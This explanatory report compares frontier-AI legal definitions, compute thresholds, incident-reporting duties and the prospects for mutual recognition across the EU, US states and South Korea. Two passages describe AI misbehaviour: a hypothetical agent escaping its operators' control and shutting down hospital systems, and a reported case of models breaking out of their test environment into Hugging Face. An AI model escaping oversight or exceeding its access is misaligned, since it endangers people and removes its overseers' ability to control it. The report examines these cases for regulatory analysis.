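# Divergent Legal Definitions of Frontier AI and the Prospects for Mutual Recognition

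## What do frontier AI laws require, and why would states recognise each other's oversight?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that a law classes as among the most capable, usually based on the amount of computation used to train it. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. Lawmakers worry that the same abilities could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, and since 2025 several jurisdictions have placed binding duties on the companies that develop these models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), and South Korea's AI Basic Act followed three weeks later. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal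 law.

These laws overlap, so a company that trains a model in one place and sells it in the others answers to several regulators, each of which requires its own documents on its own timetable. States could instead rely on one another's oversight, as financial regulators have done for decades with banks, exchanges and clearing houses.

### Training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 or 10^26. The laws count all the operations, however long training takes. Some commentaries wrongly define FLOP as operations "per second", which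 would measure how fast a computer runs.

A developer can work out the figure in two ways, both of which appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually used. The Commission's example uses the H100, a common AI chip, with an assumed peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, a cluster of 25,000 chips passes 10^25 FLOP after a little over nine days and 10^26 after about three months.

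The other method estimates training compute from the model itself. For many large language models, the formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. The six counts roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the correction to the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below any frontier threshold.

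Lawmakers like to use training compute because developers can estimate it early. Companies reserve their chips months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and accepts an error of up to 30%. Models have also generally become more capable as developers used more compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the main objection, that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less compute than the legal threshold.

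### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

The figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. It left the technical definition to the Department of Commerce. As a placeholder until the department wrote one, the order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

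President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state laws kept its computing threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set the line at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", wording taken from the order. South Korea uses the same figure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, EU negotiators used the order's threshold as a benchmark, as they were settling their chapter on general-purpose models at about the time the order came out. They chose a threshold ten times lower, and EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the AI Act's most heavily regulated class.

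### The duties that most regimes share

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six US state bills, an AI company's proposal, the commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The same few duties recurred across the frameworks. Korea's law, which CSIS did not include, has similar versions of most of them.

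Frontier AI laws require a developer to write and publish a safety framework that explains how it will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The published version often leaves out trade secrets and security details. In California and New York, a large developer must also comply with its own framework, which makes its promises legally binding.

In a **risk assessment**, the developer examines whether a particular model could contribute to severe harm. California and New York define this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon. The EU's Code adds wider social risks, including large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights.

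**Mitigation.** If the assessment finds a danger, the developer must reduce it, for instance by restricting who may use the model. The US state laws largely let the company choose how. In Korea, the developer must then reassess the risk to confirm that the measure worked.

**Incident reporting.** The developer tells a regulator when something has gone seriously wrong. The regimes differ over what counts as serious and how quickly the report is due.

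### One model, four regulators

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has several billion dollars of annual revenue and no office in Europe or Korea. Early in 2027 it plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and it intends to sell the resulting model in California, New York, the EU and Korea.

The developer's filing duties begin before training. Once it knows that the run will cross the EU threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it reached the number. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before the model goes on sale there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. To develop, deploy or operate the model in New York, the developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement names its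 contacts and, if the firm is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. New York also charges large developers a share of the office's running costs, which California's law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California does not require registration, but the developer must publish its framework on its website.

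When a company releases a model, some of the same work counts under more than one law. California and New York require nearly identical transparency reports, and both accept a system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish alongside a new model. The EU requires separate documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies that signed the Code to submit their safety framework and a report on the model through a secure platform, while companies that have not signed must explain how they intend to comply. Providers must also produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

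Korea also requires the developer to send the Ministry of Science and ICT its documents on risk management and incident response within three months of determining that the model falls under the law, according to Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The developer needs a domestic representative too, because its worldwide revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, or about $662 million at the rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry is generally holding off on fines for at least the first year.

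Companies must keep reporting after they release a model. They send California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office each a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so sending the summary to California does not satisfy New York's requirement.

Now suppose that the model, acting as an agent, slips out of its operators' control and shuts down hospital systems in all four markets, and patients die. The developer faces these deadlines:

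| Regulator | When the report is due | Source |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | 24 hours, then a response report within 7 days and a resolution report within 15 | Eichen |
| EU: AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death | CSIS |
| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; also 24 hours to a suitable public authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York State Senate |
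| California: Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; also 24 hours to a suitable public authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State of California |

For a company of this size, the routine filings are probably a modest expense. Duplication is a bigger problem during an incident, when the people who understand the failure are busy containing it. In the same few days, they must describe it to several authorities under different definitions, before they know much about the cause.

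However, a second regulator may ask about something the first does not. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, as the Chinese journalist 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Under California's definition, an intrusion that injures nobody is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it does harm on a catastrophic scale or if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day deadline. An intrusion like this one could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

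The wider duty existed on paper but did little good at the time. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission gained its power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reported that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Extra filings help catch more problems only if somebody has the time and skill to read them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36.

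### Home states, host states and recognition

In financial regulation, a firm's home state is the one that primarily oversees it, and a host state is one it sells into. Here, "state" means a country, a member of a federation, or the EU. For the developer above, California is the home state, and the EU, Korea and New York are host states.

American AI companies have a home supervisor only in a loose sense. California has binding rules but mostly collects documents. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, but only by agreement with the companies. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as having signed such agreements.

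Recognition means that a host state accepts another state's rules, supervision or test results in place of its own. In finance, some recognition is unilateral and some is by treaty. In the hospital failure, it might mean that Korea accepts the report the developer has already sent to New York, or that the EU relies on an American evaluation of the model's ability to assist with biological weapons.

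The case for mutual recognition rests partly on the developer's costs, but more on regulators' shortage of specialists. Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them can earn more at the companies. If four authorities run the same test on the same model, three of them could have spent the time on something else. Recognition also gives a host state a reason to deal directly with the home regulator, which is usually closer to the engineers.

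The case against recognition is that the host state's residents bear the risk if the home state's oversight fails. A home state has jobs and tax revenue at stake in its AI companies, and its voters may care less about harm abroad. A host that defers also gets less practice examining models, and an authority that has never examined one is poorly placed to judge whether another authority did so properly.

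The legal definitions first raise the questions of whether both states regulate the model and, if they do, whether the duties they impose match.

Suppose the San Francisco developer also sells a smaller model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk. The model falls below California's threshold, so California imposes no duties for it and has no file on it. The EU therefore has no Californian oversight to rely on. The number of models in this position depends on where each law sets its threshold and on whether a regulator can designate a model, which means bringing it under the law even though it falls below the threshold.

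Both states have rules for the larger model, so the host must decide whether California's rules achieve what its own are meant to achieve. CSIS found that the regimes govern models in similar ways but differ on what they govern, which suggests that a host would find California's procedures familiar but the range of harms they cover narrower. For example, if Korea accepted California's 15-day incident report in place of its own 24-hour one, the ministry could wait two weeks for an explanation of an outage at Korean hospitals.

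## How do the laws define the models they cover?

Frontier AI laws all use training compute to pick out a top tier of models, but they differ in how much weight they give it. In the EU, the compute figure is a starting point, and the European Commission can add models to the tier or remove them. In California, New York and Illinois, the figure alone decides whether a model is in the tier. Those states then use a developer's revenue to determine whether it owes the full set of duties.

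| Clause | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | Above 10^23 FLOP: probably a general-purpose model. Above 10^25: presumed systemic risk | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| What computation counts | Everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including private synthetic data | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Same as California | Same as California |
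| Revenue or cost test | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties | Same as California; $100 million in compute costs before March 2026 | Same as California |
| Designation power | Commission | None | None | None |
| Way out above the figure | Provider can rebut the presumption | None | None | None |
| Who may update the figure | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature, on yearly advice | Legislature | Legislature, on yearly advice |

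### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act covers all general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can form part of many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

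That wording includes no numerical threshold, so the European Commission supplied one in its 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after concluding that its example models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

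The European Commission treats its compute threshold for general-purpose models as a guide. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the AI Act.

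A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition contains no number, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The presumption stands unless the provider disproves it.

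The provider argues that its model does not belong in the tier in the same notification where it reports the compute. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training has not finished, and details of the model's architecture and data. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of exclusion than one at 3 × 10^26. Safeguards such as filters count only towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk, so a model that would have top-level capabilities without them still belongs in the tier.

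The provider must meet the tier's duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission applies seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, these include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Because a model can qualify through its impact as well as its capabilities, a moderately capable model with a very large number of users could be designated.

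The Commission can also designate models whose providers should have notified it and did not. Those providers' duties run from when the model met the test, and the Commission can fine them. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider has no extra duties until it learns of the decision. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, that provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

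Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption. The provider can contest the classification at notification, when the model is probably near its most impressive compared with other systems. If newer systems overtake it two years later, the provider has no stated right to reopen the question.

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones requires an agreed way to measure capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests an approach. Compute remains the only numerical test in Article 51.

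### California's test of the model and the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The state then classifies the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so the law applies before the model is finished. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, and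 only they face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

A laboratory with $300 million in revenue could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and California would require little of it beyond a web page and incident reports. The EU would impose the same systemic-risk duties on it as on Google, because the EU tier has no revenue test. Investors often fund AI laboratories long before customers do, so a company could raise billions and train one of the strongest models in the world without becoming a large developer in California. Even a company whose revenue passes California's threshold in March does not become a large developer until the following January.

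The two systems also differ on when the law starts to apply. The EU regulates providers that place a model on its market, although they must notify the European Commission before they do so. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include using a model internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The EU's rules would not cover a model that a company kept strictly for its own research, while California's law would cover its developer from the start of training.

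California's law does not let the state designate models below its compute threshold or let companies rebut coverage of models above it. A company whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations cannot seek an exemption if the model turns out to be mediocre, and the state cannot cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations even if its capabilities are alarming. The legislature acknowledged the second problem in the bill's findings, stating that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, and that this might call for more legislation.

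### How New York and Illinois came to match

New York started with a different definition. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made with more than $5 million of compute by knowledge distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, with an exception for accredited colleges.

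Hochul signed that version on condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's split between frontier and large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new test for large developers as based on revenue instead of compute. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

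These changes made New York's law narrower in one way and wider in another. It no longer covers distilled models, which can come close to a frontier model's abilities with far less compute. But as computing gets cheaper, dropping the cost floor will bring in models that the original Act would have missed. Once 10^26 operations cost $90 million, for example, the amended Act would cover a model trained with slightly more than that, while the original would not.

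Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences. But New York's ownership disclosures and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents are duties and do not affect which models the law covers.

Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that passed the first chamber) has the same compute figure, counting rule and $500 million revenue test. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, also says the Illinois definition matches California's. One small difference is that Illinois limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory could not be a frontier developer there. California's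 chapter doesn't define the word.

California and Illinois both left out the 2023 executive order's lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations falls outside both states' definitions. It would normally fall outside the EU's as well, since it generates neither language nor images.

### Which operations count

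A threshold works only if developers know which operations to add up. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges several sets of model weights, it adds the compute that went into each.

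The Commission excludes safety tests from the total, along with failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned and the training of auxiliary models that score another model's answers. It also excludes the training of the parent model in distillation.

In California and Illinois, the training compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Neither state's law mentions synthetic data, and that omission could decide whether a model near the threshold is covered.

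Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. It spends another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through rewards for good answers, and 1 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. The total under the Commission's method is 1.05 × 10^26. Counting only the items on California's list gives 9.5 × 10^25, just under the state's threshold. A court might add the synthetic data, since "shall include" does not clearly mean "include only". Until a court rules, the developer can reasonably argue that the model is not a frontier model under California law.

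Distillation produces a larger gap. If the parent model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller model took 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the parent's outputs for it, the EU counts only the 5 × 10^24. California's list does not mention the parent's training either. New York's original Act would have covered the smaller model if its compute cost more than $5 million. Now, across these four regimes, only the EU's designation power could bring the smaller model into a top tier.

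Other differences matter less in practice. The US states count both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations. Developers train large models mostly with floating-point arithmetic, so the totals should be close. The EU's 30% error margin could matter more often, since a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The California and Illinois definitions include no margin.

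A model's total training compute can also rise after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP enters the systemic-risk tier if further training takes it past 10^25, so providers below the threshold must keep tracking training compute. California and Illinois also add the compute from a developer's later training to that of the original run.

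### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies train existing models further. The EU regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10^26 FLOP, which few could afford.

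If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses one third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In this example, that is thirty times lower. A developer's secrecy about its training run can therefore make regulation more likely for the companies that build on its model.

Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on all the duties of that tier, including notification. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier only has to document its own changes and data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

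The original developer can also shift responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

In California, even a lightly modified version of a frontier model is arguably a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. However, the California Legislature defined a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning has not used 10^26 operations, so it should not count as a frontier developer. Illinois left out that phrase. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which probably has the same effect but gives a small company less certainty.

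California considered a more explicit rule in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### Who can change the number

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators and update the Annex XIII criteria for designation.

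The Commission has been slow to use the power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from February that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The official text consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act. The EU therefore began enforcing its rules in August with the number negotiators had chosen in 2023.

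In California, the legislature sets the threshold. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which the legislature need not adopt. The department must favour definitions that are simple to apply, that let developers know early whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can verify. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that this suits the law's purposes.

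Illinois has a weaker version, in which its emergency management agency may recommend updates in an annual report starting in 2029. Davis Wright Tremaine describes New York's Department of Financial Services as having broad rulemaking authority, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition. So the department can probably clarify how developers should count compute, but it probably cannot replace the 10^26 threshold with another number.

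An agency can act faster than a legislature and usually knows more about the technology. But a threshold written into a statute has more democratic backing, and companies have fewer grounds to challenge it in court.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same size as the US threshold. As in the EU, the executive can change the number without new legislation. To fall in the tier, a system must also use the most advanced AI techniques and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer could therefore argue that a model above the threshold is outside the tier, much as it could under EU rules.

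China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, have no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A small public chatbot can therefore face more scrutiny than a large model that a company uses only internally. A 2024 safety framework from a Chinese standards committee proposed registering AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gave no figure.

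### The federal proposals

According to Maldonado, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would add a federal definition that matches California's. If Congress passed it, one federal and three state laws would use the same definition, and California's Department of Technology would have little reason to recommend a different one.

Members of Congress have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A federal definition in any of them could therefore coexist with the state definitions.

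### A fixed figure or a moving frontier

Maldonado argues that the legal threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations when no model on the market had crossed it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The threshold has since become less suited to its purpose. As companies buy more chips, more models cross it, including some that are no longer exceptional, while more efficient training keeps some capable models below it. Training compute also leaves out much of the computing that reasoning models do, because it happens when they answer a question.

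Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track risk more closely but would do badly on the criteria that California set for its own review. A developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it, so it could not know early whether the law applied. An outside regulator can check chip records more easily than it can judge whether a company tried hard enough to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. Compute is also hard to manipulate, whereas a developer with a reason to score below a threshold could test less thoroughly.

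A law can combine a compute threshold with a capability test, and how it does so determines which models stay covered. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. Because the capability test was tied to 2024 performance, the law would have covered more models each year as the industry improved. The EU's capability standard moves with the best models, which keeps its systemic-risk tier small if the Commission uses its powers.

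If the law is meant to cover dangerous models, a relative threshold will eventually exempt some that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. The EU's approach makes more sense if the main concern is unfamiliar systems, since regulators know least about the newest ones. California and the states that followed it define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as deaths and dollars, but they choose which models to cover using a number that measures neither.

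A foreign regulator can determine a model's status more easily under the US method. A Korean official who knows a model's training compute can usually tell whether it is a frontier model in California, and needs only the developer's revenue to know which duties apply. The official could not determine the model's EU status from compute alone, because the Commission may have designated it as a model with systemic risk or accepted a rebuttal. The official would have to check the list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and update, subject to trade secrets.

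## Which models fall under one law but not another?

The laws differ mostly over models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that these models pose systemic risk, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea place no frontier duties on them. The laws give less intuitive results for distilled and modified models. Four hypothetical models cover the main cases, and New York and Illinois would treat them much as California would.

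### Four models under three laws

Model A comes from a Californian start-up with $200 million in annual revenue, which trained it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm of that size could afford this, since the European Commission puts the cost of reaching the EU threshold in the tens of millions of euros. In the EU, the start-up must notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is less capable than the best models, but the Commission wants arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. California and Korea place no frontier duties on the model because it used half the compute that either law requires. The start-up's revenue doesn't change this, since California considers revenue only once a developer has passed the compute threshold.

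California's legislature partly intended this gap. The bill's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Training Model B took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has $10 billion in revenue. The EU and California both apply their full duties. Korea does so only if the model also meets two other conditions, which the law firm BKL describes as state-of-the-art technology and a broad effect. The developer might dispute that its technology is state of the art, since the research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI had already used more than twice as much compute for Grok 3 in early 2025.

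Model C is a distilled model. A company pays for access to Model B, collects its answers and trains a small model on them, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all. In the EU this is an ordinary general-purpose model, so the company has only the basic documentation and copyright duties. California and Korea impose no frontier duties on the company.

If Model B's own developer had done the distilling, the small model's status under EU law would be less clear. The Commission gives distillation as one reason for treating a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. The same duties might then apply to the small model as to Model B, even though the Commission does not count Model B's compute toward the small model's total. California's law probably does not cover the small model, whoever distilled it. The law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents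 involving models below the threshold.

Model D starts as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. One firm trained it with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second firm then added 3.5 × 10^25. Because the addition exceeds a third of the original compute, the EU regards the second firm as the provider of a new model with systemic risk. The EU excuses many open-source providers from writing technical documentation and appointing a representative, but not providers of models with systemic risk, so neither firm is exempt.

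Under California's law, the modified model is a frontier model because its total compute is 1.25 × 10^26 operations. But the first firm never trained a model above the threshold, and the second used only 3.5 × 10^25 operations itself, so the model may have no frontier developer. The state could argue that its counting rule, which includes the original run, applies to developers as well as models. Korea also counts cumulative compute, so the model appears to meet its compute test, and whether Korean law covers it would depend on the other two conditions.

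| Model | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $200 million revenue | Systemic-risk tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue | Systemic-risk tier | Full duties | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |
| C: distilled from B with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Ordinary general-purpose duties | Not covered | Not covered |
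| D: 9 × 10^25 FLOP, plus 3.5 × 10^25 by a second firm | Systemic-risk tier, with the second firm as provider | Frontier model, perhaps with no frontier developer | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |

### How many real models are in the gap

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it believed used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. It gives a compute figure for 25 of them, and only two are above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The other 23 fall between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, though two of them are right at the EU threshold. Epoch had too little information to give a figure for the remaining eight, all from OpenAI and Google.

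These are outsiders' estimates, because many developers no longer publish their compute. Where Epoch knows the number of parameters and the size of the training data, or the chips and the time they ran, it calculates the total much as the Commission's formulas do. Otherwise it estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models usually needed to reach similar scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the benchmark method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it.

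Published counts of models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold differ widely for spring 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' April news brief, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, attributes the figure of 12 to Epoch. Less than two weeks later, the same publisher's *Epoch AI May 2026* put the number at more than 30, again citing Epoch, and could not explain the increase. A third figure, about 18, is probably the difference between the two.

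It is very unlikely that 18 models crossed the threshold in 12 days. Epoch had already counted more than 30 a year earlier, in June 2025, and *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) still cited that figure in May 2026. The 12 must therefore come from a narrower count. It may cover only "notable" models, Epoch's label for models that are, for example, highly cited or widely used. Or it may count companies, since the 33 models came from exactly 12 developers. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave a similar number, 11 providers worldwide, in April 2025.

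None of these figures is a good count for the end of 2026. During 2024, developers announced roughly two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Even if that pace had not increased, the total would now be around 70. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above a given threshold. Epoch first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024. It then projects how many notable models developers will release and counts those above the threshold. Of its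 three scenarios, the median continues past trends, with the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, and the other two are plausible extremes.

| Epoch AI's scenarios | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
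| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
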